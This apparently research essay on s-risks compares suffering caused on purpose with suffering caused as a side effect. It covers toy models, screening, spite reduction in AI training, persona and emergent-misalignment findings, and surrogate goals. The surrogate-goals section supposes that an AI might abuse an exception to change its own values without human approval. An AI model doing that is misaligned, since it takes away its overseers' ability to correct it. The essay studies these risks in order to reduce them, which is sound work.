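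They also argue that most people today would prefer others to be happy, all else being equal, and that people cause so much suffering mainly out of indifference or laziness. Societies tend to ban hurting people but not helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to make some powerless group suffer and 95% objected, the society would probably have laws against it, and fewer than 5% would do it.

That example works less well if the people who want suffering also hold power. DiGiovanni notes that sadism correlates with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually manipulative and eager for power. A law that restrains 5% of citizens may not restrain a dictator. Still, DiGiovanni agrees that any given agent is unlikely to aim to create suffering.

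Indifference has already caused suffering on a huge scale, most obviously in factory farming. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions the worry that our treatment of animals is a bad sign for artificial minds, which we might also regard mainly as tools. We may find it even harder to empathise with artificial minds than with animals.

But indifference doesn't guarantee that anybody suffers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if agents don't care about their tools, the tools' welfare will depend on what the work happens to involve. For animals, that could be bad, because evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. An animal escapes from pain quickly but prolongs pleasure, so pain has to be stronger to have the same effect on learning. A single injury can also reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single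 meal could increase it. Engineers who design minds from scratch needn't copy this imbalance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that engineers could probably avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity, so even a little concern for the tools might prevent much of it.

They are discussing net welfare, though, whereas an s-risk depends on the amount of suffering. If a trillion artificial workers were happy and a billion were in agony, the workforce could have positive welfare overall and still contain more suffering than Earth ever has.

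### How much suffering can the same resources produce?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that agential suffering could be more severe because a mind built to do a job is optimised for the job, while somebody who wants suffering could build minds optimised for suffering. They think such minds might be "orders of magnitude" more efficient at producing conscious experience. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only some of that energy supports conscious experience, and a smaller share supports the most intense experiences.

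They don't put numbers on the last two steps. If each were 10%, only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2% of a person's energy would go into peak experience, and a mind that used all its energy that way would be 500 times as efficient. That figure is probably too high for a comparison with artificial workers, which have no body to keep warm. It may also be impossible to build a mind that does nothing but suffer, if agony depends on memory, perception and other brain functions.

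Many agents who want suffering would not care about producing it efficiently. A sadist may want a particular person to suffer, or want victims who can beg. A retributivist wants to punish wrongdoers, which creating new victims would not achieve. A dictator who hates a minority might build camps that are hardly more efficient at producing suffering than a badly run farm. The efficiency argument applies best to an agent that wants as much suffering as possible and doesn't care who suffers, such as an AI that resulted from a near miss.

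### Putting the two arguments together

We can combine the arguments in one inequality. Let f be the share of all resources that agents use to cause suffering on purpose, and g the share that goes into activities that cause suffering as a side effect. Let r be how many times more suffering the deliberate use produces per unit of resources. Deliberate suffering is greater if

f × r > g

With f = 0.001 and g = 0.1, r has to exceed 100. These numbers are only illustrations, and changing them moves the threshold a lot.

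| Deliberate share (f) | Incidental share (g) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The argument that few agents want suffering is about f and g, and the argument about efficiency is about r, so neither can settle the question alone. Someone who is sure that sadists will be rare still has to judge whether their efficiency at causing suffering outweighs their rarity.

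It also matters whether we use typical values or averages. Suppose that f = 0.001, g = 0.1, and r has a 90% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 10,000. Then there is a 90% chance that incidental suffering is ten times as great as deliberate suffering. But r averages 1,009, so expected deliberate suffering is about ten times as great as expected incidental suffering. Similarly, an f of 0.001 could mean that cruel agents control a thousandth of the resources in every future, or that they control everything in one future out of a thousand.

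People who care about s-risks usually judge them by the expected amount of suffering. DiGiovanni's case for focusing on s-risks assumes that we could prevent much more suffering by steering away from the worst outcomes than by improving the typical outcome. He says the case also depends on the worst outcomes not being so unlikely that we can ignore them in practice. Someone who distrusts arguments based on tiny probabilities of enormous harm therefore has a reason to give more weight to incidental s-risks.

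### What has anyone estimated?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz come closest to estimating f. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals that match our considered values as on goals that directly oppose them. They call their numbers "wild guesses", and they don't estimate what share of all resources the two kinds of goal would take up together. If that share were 4%, f would be about 0.001, as in the example. If it were 40%, f would be about 0.01 and the threshold for r would fall to 10.

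They needed the ratio to estimate whether future agents would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they would create, as judged by somebody who cares only about reducing what is bad. They assumed a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, and that, if so, altruists would spend 25% of their resources on helping them. Of all the resources that agents spend for or against our values, 1/40 = 2.5% would then create suffering and 0.2 × 0.25 × 39/40 ≈ 5% would relieve it. So agents would relieve about twice as much suffering as they created.

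This result reverses if the ratio is below about 21 to 1. At 10 to 1, which one critic considers the highest reasonable figure, agents would create 10% and relieve 4.5%.

One argument for a lower ratio is that the agents who spread furthest will probably be those who like spreading life, and that more life means more suffering. But that suffering is a by-product, so it belongs in g. If we lower the ratio for this reason and then use it to calculate f, we will count incidental suffering as deliberate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own calculation instead leaves out new incidental suffering, because it includes only the new suffering that agents create on purpose.

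Nobody seems to have estimated g, but a rough calculation can show how large incidental suffering could get. A one-in-a-million chance that a civilisation fills a million planets with wildlife like Earth's would add as much expected suffering as one more Earth. A one-in-a-thousand chance would add as much as a thousand more.

There doesn't seem to be a more recent estimate that separates the two kinds either. DiGiovanni's 2023 guide reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable causes of s-risks are agents with advanced technology who are willing to cause massive suffering to achieve their goals, "intentionally or not". Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) reviews risk factors that others have proposed, such as conflict, malevolent actors and large-scale space colonisation, without ranking them. He adds that the ability to create vast numbers of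 new beings seems to be a basic risk factor, since severe misery would be relatively limited if the number of beings were fixed. That ability would increase the harm from both indifferent and cruel agents, so it doesn't help much in comparing them.

### Suffering that people use

Agents who use suffering to get something else are harder to compare with agents who want it or don't care about it, because how much suffering they cause depends on what they need it for.

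An overseer who whips his workers has a reason not to whip them too much, since injured workers produce less. His r is therefore modest, but a whole economy could run on forced labor, so overseers like him could control a large share of resources. An interrogator or a regime that tortures dissidents has less reason to hold back.

Threats could be much worse per unit of resources, since a threatener picks whatever its target dreads most. If the target cares about the total amount of suffering, an efficient threatener would threaten to create minds optimised for suffering, the same minds a suffering maximiser would create. The threatener could therefore reach the same r without wanting anyone to suffer.

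Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this kind of blackmail to involve few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for a low f, but threats could still cause more suffering than indifference. If r is 1,000 and g is 0.1, carried-out threats would do so once they took up more than a ten-thousandth of all resources. DiGiovanni also argues that advanced AIs would have the same well-studied reasons to fight as rational people do, even when both sides would do better to compromise.

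Threats and indifference are also likely to cause suffering in different futures. If no powerful agent cares about suffering, threats to cause it are useless, but indifferent agents might cause a great deal as a side effect. If compassionate agents are powerful, they will probably reduce incidental suffering but give others a reason to make threats. The risk from threats may be greatest when power is divided between agents who care about suffering and agents who don't. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate f and g separately, as if they varied independently.

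The comparison also depends on whether we count suffering used as a means as agential. The table gives made-up numbers for five sources of suffering in one imaginary future. The unit is the suffering that neglected workers experience per unit of resources.

| Source | Share of resources | Suffering per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who neglect their workers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Owners who use pain to make workers work | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
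| Threateners who carry out failed threats | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Sadists and avengers with particular victims | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Agents that want as much suffering as possible | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.27. On the ends-only reading, only the last two rows are agential, and they account for about 7% of the suffering. On the ends-and-means reading, the agential share is about 63%, because it also includes the forced work and the threats. On the foresight reading, it is 100% if the owners know that their neglected workers suffer. So two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which kind of s-risk is larger. Comparing the rows is more useful, because they don't depend on the definition.

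### Does intended harm hurt more, or only seem worse?

We have little data on the size of agential and incidental s-risks, so most people's views about it probably rest on intuition. Baumann warns that we tend to treat examples that come to mind easily as more representative than they are. Experiments on pain and blame suggest that intent itself affects how bad a harm seems, both to the victim and to others.

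In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), Gray and Wegner tested whether a shock hurts more if the person receiving it thinks somebody meant it. They paired each of 43 participants with a partner who was really a member of the research team. The partner chose between giving the participant an electric shock and playing a harmless tone. Sometimes the participant got the shock the partner had chosen, and sometimes the partner chose the tone but the participant got a shock anyway. According to Discover, participants could see what the partner had chosen and whether the machine would reverse the choice, so they always knew when a shock was coming.

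On a scale from one to seven, participants rated the shocks 3.62 on average when they thought the partner had chosen them and 3.00 when they thought the partner hadn't. Seven meant "extremely uncomfortable", according to Scientific American's *Pain on Purpose Hurts More*. Harvard Gazette's *Pain is more intense when inflicted on purpose* (2008) reports that participants also seemed to get used to the unintended shocks but not to the intended ones.

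If this is right, our intuition that deliberate cruelty is worse for its victims is partly accurate, and r should be a little higher than the physical harm alone suggests. But the higher rating was only about a fifth above the lower one, whereas the example with f = 0.001 needs r to be above 100. Later experiments on deliberately inflicted pain have had mixed results. The gap might grow over long periods if victims keep getting used to accidental pain but not to cruelty, though a short experiment with mild shocks is weak evidence about that.

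The effect also depends on what the victim believes rather than what the agent intends. Gray and Wegner's participants were wrong about who their partners were, but the shocks they thought were deliberate still hurt more. A neglected artificial mind might likewise suffer more if it thought somebody was tormenting it. A hen or a simulated creature with no idea that anyone had caused its pain would not suffer more, even if a sadist had caused it.

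*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) examines how people judge harm to others. The Huffington Post describes a scenario in which the head of a profit-sharing company makes a bad investment that costs his employees part of their pay. Some participants read that he did it on purpose, and others that it was an honest mistake. Those who thought it was deliberate rated the pay cut as more harmful, although the employees lost the same amount in both versions.

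People might overestimate intentional harm because they are angry and have no other way to express it. To test this, Ames and Fiske gave participants a series of damage figures and asked them to write the total in one space and an amount for punishment in another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that participants still overestimated the total when they thought the harm was intentional. Paying people to be accurate didn't remove the bias. Ames and Fiske found that the desire to blame somebody fully accounted for the effect.

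This is a reason to distrust comparisons based on imagining a planet of torturers next to a planet of careless farmers. Even if both contained the same amount of suffering, we would probably think the torturers' planet contained more, and a guess at r based on that impression would be too high. People can also blame the indifferent, as they did Knobe's chairman, so we may most underestimate suffering that seems to be nobody's fault, such as that of voiceless minds whose makers had no way of detecting it.

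We don't know how large this bias is for astronomical harms, since a pay cut is a far smaller harm than an s-risk. It also doesn't show that agential s-risks are smaller than incidental ones, because the argument about efficiency doesn't rely on outrage. The bias mainly gives us a reason to write down f, g and r separately, and to estimate how many minds would suffer, how badly and for how long before asking who intended it.

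## Which interventions does the classification point to?

Even for someone who can't say which kind of s-risk is larger, an agent's motive seems to matter for preventing both. If meat grown without animals became cheap, a farm owner might stop keeping hens in cages, but a sadist would have no interest in it. Some proposals therefore suit agents who intend suffering, and others suit agents who don't mind it. Several work on both, and a few reduce one kind of risk while increasing the other.

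### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. To reduce such people's influence on the long-term future, they propose changing who gets power rather than changing people's motives. They suggest developing tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, and using them to screen candidates for posts such as head of government. They also propose making sure that the first people to have their brains copied into computers score low on malevolence, according to the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*.

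Screening would be hard. According to *What is malevolence?*, people with strong dark traits tend to conceal them, and such traits are compatible with sincere moral convictions. About 3% of people who took surveys on a website that measures these traits gave answers that would be concerning in somebody with influence over very powerful AI, though visitors to such a website may not be typical. If 3% of 1,000 candidates for a post were malevolent, and a test caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, it would turn away 24 malevolent people and 97 others. Only six of the remaining 879 candidates would be malevolent, so the share would fall from 3% to 0.7%. But four in five of the people rejected would not be malevolent, and voters and parties might not accept that.

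Condemning malevolent people more loudly probably wouldn't help. *What is malevolence?* warns that treating any dark trait as proof that someone is irredeemable makes us reluctant to suspect others of having one and less willing to admit our own. It recommends compassion together with firm action to remove dangerous people from power.

Screening also addresses more than agential s-risks. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being *or to fail to value it*. This covers both a leader who wants a minority to suffer and one who would let them starve to save money. According to the EA Forum entry, malevolence is probably best regarded as a risk factor rather than a separate kind of risk, because its bad influence is so broad.

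### Arguing against retribution

We can't screen out everyone who wants wrongdoers to suffer, because too many people do. Knutsson thinks ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats are plausibly risk factors for s-risks. He takes this from the philosopher John Leslie, whose 1996 list of "risks from philosophy" that might lead to human extinction includes avenging justice.

The remedy would be to persuade people that suffering is never good just because somebody deserves it. They could still support fining a cheat to deter others or locking up a dangerous person. They would lose only their reason to keep punishing after punishment stopped achieving anything, which is the part of retribution that could last forever.

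The sentencing experiments give some reason to doubt that arguments would change behaviour. Carlsmith's participants said they preferred deterrence but sentenced offenders according to desert. Arguments might have more effect on laws, or on the instructions that developers give AI systems, since people write those down and have to defend them. Knutsson adds that even if an idea increases some risk, it doesn't follow that anyone should silence it, or that it does more harm than good overall.

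### Reducing spite in AI training

An AI's goals may be easier to influence than a dictator's, because developers choose how to train it. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally work to preserve them. If developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended but keep it from becoming spiteful, the benefit could last indefinitely.

The proposed interventions correspond to the ways training might produce spite. Developers could select agents by how well they do rather than by whether they beat their rivals. They could reward agents for benefiting others. They could drop games like Chicken, in which players gain by seeming committed to a crash, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. If a system learns by imitating human examples, developers could tell the people providing them not to retaliate pointlessly. Developers could also search for situations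 that provoke excessive punishment and penalise it, since agents that always cooperate in training would never reveal it.

Macé and colleagues don't claim to know that this would work. They think it would matter most if alignment failed, but in that case it's unclear how training would affect an AI's final goals. Developers also need a way to tell a spiteful agent from one that punishes for good reason, because they want AIs to be able to deter uncooperative behaviour.

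Most of the recent experimental work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) listed three candidate topics for the Center's research with language models: the characters or "personas" that models develop, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI could help with research on strategy. The Center chose personas. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a persona as a set of traits that tend to occur together, so that training a model to show one trait may bring out others. The agenda says the Center is now "primarily concerned" with the deliberate creation of suffering, and names spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits to study. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* reports that it has since narrowed this work to malevolent personas.

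One technique from this work is inoculation prompting. Researchers train the model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In a toy test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less overall. Later papers listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* found that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring the trait out, and that the technique can weaken traits researchers want to keep.

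The same list gives a reason to doubt that filtering cruel examples out of the training data would be enough. A researcher trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. A more direct test of Macé's worries would check whether training on games with a fixed total score makes models spiteful in other situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in December 2025 that it had investigated this but had not yet published the results.

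In its persona agenda, the Center also says it would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to us than malicious. This would turn an agential risk into an incidental one. That is an improvement if deliberately caused suffering is much more intense per unit of resources, but an indifferent AI could still fill a galaxy with neglected minds.

### Surrogate goals

A ruthless rival could exploit an AI that wants to prevent suffering by threatening to cause it. Making the AI care less about suffering would defeat the AI's purpose. A surrogate goal would instead give the rival something harmless to threaten.

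In the earlier threat model, compliance is worth 10 to the threatener. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out its threat, which causes 100 units of suffering. Suppose the target yields 80% of the time. Suppose it also comes to hate blue glass beads, and takes a threat to make a hundred tonnes of them exactly as seriously as the threat of suffering. The threatener would lose only 1.9 by making the beads, so it has a small reason to threaten that instead.

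| Threat | Chance that the target yields | Threatener's loss if the target refuses | Value to the threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 0.8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Beads, taken just as seriously | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.62 |
| Beads, taken less seriously | 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.43 |
| Beads, taken more seriously | 0.9 | 1.9 | 8.81 |

If the target takes the threat of beads as seriously as the threat of suffering, expected suffering falls from 20 to 0. The target still gives in 80% of the time, but in the other 20% of cases it now faces beads instead of 100 units of suffering. If it takes the beads less seriously, the threatener goes back to threatening suffering. If it takes them more seriously, it gives in more often than before and becomes more attractive to threaten.

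A surrogate goal is approximately a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (published by the Center in April 2026) describes this as a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. He considers such changes unusually robust because the agents needn't agree on what is fair, and because in his main examples each side demands as much as it would have anyway. An AI that demanded more would be more likely to make demands that clash with others', and one that demanded less could be exploited.

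DiGiovanni adds that the AI can keep its values. It only needs a policy of being as likely to give in to a bead threat as to an equally credible threat of suffering that would take slightly more resources to carry out.

There are several conditions under which a surrogate goal fails:

- The threatener has to believe in it. At a loss of 1.9, the bead threat is worth making only if the chance of success stays above about 79.8%. If beads were cheaper and lost the threatener only 1, it would accept 78.2%. Even if they were free, it would need 76%. Cheap beads can therefore make up for a little doubt but not much.
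- The target mustn't become more stubborn because it expects beads. Suppose it reasons that failed threats are now harmless and starts yielding only half the time. If half of all threateners ignore the surrogate goal, their threats cause 50 units of suffering each on average. Averaged over all threateners, that is 25, which is *worse* than the original 20.
- The threatener mustn't want suffering for itself. The mild avenger in the earlier example, who values a refuser's suffering at 0.02 per unit, loses nothing by carrying out its threat, so threatening suffering is worth 8 to it and beads only 7.62. A spiteful agent that just wanted to frustrate the target might be satisfied with beads, if the target really hated them.

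The stubborn target shows why the order of decisions may matter. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already hates beads has much more to lose when it decides how firmly to resist than someone who decides on its behalf without minding beads. DiGiovanni distinguishes two safeguards. The first is not to penalise threateners who switch to beads, which a target could satisfy by resisting everybody half the time. That target would still fail the second, stricter test, which is to resist only as much as it would have if it had known that this threatener wouldn't switch. He says it's an open question whether the stricter test is necessary.

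Threateners might also demand more once conflict is less harmful, or the two sides might end up bargaining over which improvement to adopt. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines them forbidding an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, no one could approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add little risk. But an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might try to use the exception, so the developers would have to define it carefully.

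There are alternatives to surrogate goals. Suppose one AI demands half the say over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree in advance that, if they clash, each will try to take over without using the device. Or they could simulate a war and honour the result. If the simulation were detailed enough for the combatants to feel pain, the simulated war would replace agential suffering with the incidental kind that Tomasik worried about.

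DiGiovanni cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, but the case for these mechanisms in AI is almost entirely theoretical. He expects AIs to use them by default, though not with overwhelming probability, and the Center's 2026 work mainly aims to keep that option open. The Center has begun testing whether current models recommend commitments that would close it off, is studying when agents would agree to such improvements, and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about them. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at this, even when he gives them a lot of background. According to its summer update, the Center's very limited capacity is holding this work back.

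### Substitutes, concern and rules

People who cause suffering as a side effect need a different kind of remedy. The simplest is to improve a painless method until they prefer it. In the earlier example of the two offers, the original plan was worth 10, and a painless route to the same goal was worth 9. If research raised the value of the painless route, an owner who is mildly sorry about the suffering would switch once it passed 9.5, and an indifferent one would switch once it passed 10. The greatest advantage of this approach is probably that it doesn't require making anyone care more about suffering.

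For artificial minds, the corresponding research would look for designs that do the work without suffering. Those designs would have to be competitive, since a company that accepted a slightly worse one might lose its customers to a rival that didn't.

Wider moral concern instead makes people willing to give up more to avoid suffering. Knutsson mentions Baumann's proposal to ensure moral concern for all sentient beings. An indifferent agent that came to disvalue each unit of suffering by more than 0.01 would accept the painless route at a value of 9, with no new technology. In his guide to s-risks, DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. He thinks this might be robust because it would help future generations, who will know much more than we do about the dangers they face.

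Rules on creating minds don't rely on price or concern. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, or artificial conscious experience. Knutsson treats the ability to create vast numbers of beings as a basic risk factor, and a rule of this kind would restrict that ability whatever people wanted to do with it. A company that had never considered whether its programs suffer would have to find out, and a torturer who obeyed the rule would have fewer victims.

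Knutsson's discussion of the ethics of risk also gives a reason for such rules. He considers it especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent for someone else's benefit, particularly when the benefit doesn't relieve anything bad. Minds that a company creates to work for it can't consent beforehand, and its customers get the benefit.

The weakness of rules is that they are hard to enforce. DiGiovanni points out that if people settle space before they have reflected together on their values, the distances between civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on reducing s-risks. A moratorium would therefore have to be in place before settlement begins, and the settlers would have to keep to it.

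### Where the two lists conflict

A threatener exploits its target's concern for suffering, so spreading that concern could increase agential risk. A moderate amount might be safe. A target that disvalues each unit of suffering by 0.02 would give up enough to take the painless route, but wouldn't give up 10 to avoid 100 units, which it disvalues by only 2 in total. However, the threatener could threaten 1,000 units instead. The target disvalues that by 20, so it would give up the 10 if it thought the threat was more than 50% likely to be real.

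A better reply is that concern would also spread to the threateners. Earlier, a threatener that didn't care about suffering gained by raising its threat from 100 units of suffering to 1,000, because the target became more likely to yield. A threatener that disvalued each unit by 0.02 would lose 4 by carrying out the smaller threat and 22 by carrying out the larger one. The smaller threat would be worth 7.2 to it and the larger 6.8, so it wouldn't escalate. Concern is most dangerous when it spreads to only some powerful agents, which is a reason to promote it as widely as possible and to work on surrogate goals at the same time.

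Building AI to care about suffering could also make near misses worse, since an error could reverse that goal. DiGiovanni lists research on AI designs that reduce the risk of near misses among the most robust targeted interventions. A surrogate goal might help here too. Suppose the reversed AI needs the same resources as the threatener to make beads or suffering. It would now aim to produce both, but 100 tonnes of beads would count for as much as 100 units of suffering and take slightly fewer resources, so it would make beads. This wouldn't work if the error reversed only the part of the goal about suffering, or if the AI ran out of easily obtained glass.

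Research on painless minds has a similar problem. Engineers who learned which features of a program make it suffer could remove them, but a sadist or a threatener could use the same knowledge to produce suffering more efficiently. If sadists are as rare as Brauner and Grosse-Holz think, indifferent makers would have far more occasions to use the knowledge, but I know of no reply that avoids the problem completely.

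Removing spite could make an AI easier to exploit, because others may offer it worse deals if they expect it not to retaliate. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be relatively small. Other agents may not know what determined the AI's preferences, or may have made their commitments before anyone changed its training, so their behaviour wouldn't depend much on how spiteful the AI was. And if reducing spite matters mostly when alignment fails, the AI made easier to exploit will usually be one that doesn't share our values. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

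The argument about information is hard to reconcile with surrogate goals, which work only if other agents can tell what an AI cares about. If AIs become good at reading each other's goals, surrogate goals become more credible, but a lack of spite also becomes easier to see. Developers could try to reveal the surrogate goal and hide the lack of spite, but a rival might wonder what they were hiding. The argument about alignment doesn't have this problem, so it seems stronger.

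Buhler's more general worry is that researchers who discuss astronomical suffering caused by sadism may mostly spread the idea, since it seems very unlikely by default that any agent would create such suffering out of sadism. But discussion might also persuade people that most forms of sadism are terrible and help those with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. Buhler doesn't know which effect is larger, and suggests looking for historical evidence of whether traits like sadism became more common as they became better known. This worry applies less to factory farming, because people can be indifferent to it without having heard of it.

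The Center studies these side effects under the name "strategic readiness", which means working out when it can intervene robustly. Much of that research isn't public, so it's hard to judge how well it addresses these objections.

### What would change each agent's behaviour?

If the classification were a good guide to interventions, agents in the same class would respond to the same interventions. The table applies the ends-and-means reading to the hard cases.

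| Agent | Class | Would it switch to a painless method? | Would it restore suffering that somebody removed? | What else might work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent farm owner | incidental | if it were cheaper | no | a law, or customers who care |
| Mildly sorry farm owner | incidental | even if it were slightly dearer | no | a law that binds competitors too |
| Makers who haven't noticed the suffering | incidental | probably, once they knew | no | a duty to test |
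| AI that mistakes suffering for happiness | incidental | no | yes | correcting its mistake |
| Overseer who uses pain to make people work | agential | if it got the work done more cheaply | yes | a ban on forced work |
| Threatener | agential | if the target had a surrogate goal | yes, until the target refuses | making threats less profitable |
| Avenger | agential | only if an apology would do | yes | arguments against retribution |
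| Sadist | agential | only with compensation | yes | keeping him from power |

As in the example of the two offers, the indifferent owner and the overseer would both switch to a cheaper painless method, but the sadist would not. The intent criterion groups the overseer with the sadist rather than with the owner. The ends-only reading would better predict who responds to this kind of remedy.

The intent criterion does much better on the next column. The overseer would restore the pain if somebody removed it, and the farm owners wouldn't. The only exception is the mistaken AI, which would also restore the suffering, though the criterion classes it as incidental because it doesn't know what it is producing. So intent predicts how an agent responds when somebody removes the suffering, but it is less useful for predicting how the agent responds when somebody offers a different way of reaching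 its goal.

### Price of avoidance

The price of avoidance, the most an agent would pay to reach its goal without the suffering, might seem more useful than the classification for choosing interventions. It predicts that the mildly sorry owner will accept a painless alternative before the indifferent owner does, although both are in the same class. We can also sometimes measure it by offering subsidies.

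The price can mislead too. In the threat model, a threatener who doesn't care about suffering would still pay up to 0.4 to get the same 80% chance of compliance without having to carry out any threats. That is more than the indifferent owner would pay, but it depends entirely on the threatener's own losses from conflict. The price also misses makers who haven't noticed the suffering, since they would offer nothing now but perhaps a great deal once they noticed. And it is zero for both the overseer and the indifferent owner, so it doesn't show that the overseer will respond to an anaesthetic by hitting harder.

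### Baumann's risk factors

Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, avoids motives almost entirely. He thinks predicting individual s-risk scenarios is highly speculative, so he looks instead for risk factors, a concept from traditional work on disasters. A risk factor isn't a disaster itself but makes one more likely or more severe. Bad governance, for instance, doesn't cause an earthquake but may hamper the response. Baumann lists advanced technological capabilities, a lack of efforts to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and law enforcement, and polarisation and divergence of values.

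These factors may compound one another, as risk factors do in health. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that the worst expected s-risks plausibly come from worlds where several factors coincide. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is one in a million with no factors, and each of the four doubles it. With one factor, the chance is two in a million, and removing that factor lowers it by one in a million. With all four, the chance is sixteen in a million, and removing any one of them lowers it by eight in a million. The best place to intervene would then be wherever several factors are already present, even if we didn't know whose motives would cause the suffering.

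This approach suits broad interventions, such as more stable political institutions, which DiGiovanni recommends because they could improve a wide range of futures. But many people already work on problems like polarisation for other reasons, as he acknowledges, so extra effort there may achieve less. A developer can also work out which games to leave out of an AI's training by thinking about spite, but not from the risk factors.

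No s-risk has happened, so nobody can test which scheme predicts them best. Factory farming, the nearest example of suffering on a huge scale, fits the risk factors only in part. It needed technology, and few people tried to prevent it. But it spread through stable countries with working police forces, where most people agreed about eating meat, so weak law enforcement and polarised values had little to do with it. A better explanation is that people would give up little to avoid the suffering.

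That may be because those two factors mostly concern harm that others would want to stop. Police can restrain a sadist whom most people fear, and divided values matter for threats because one side cares about suffering and the other doesn't. Neither helps much when everyone except the victims is content with the arrangement. Although Baumann's list doesn't mention intent, half of it seems to fit agential risks better than incidental ones.
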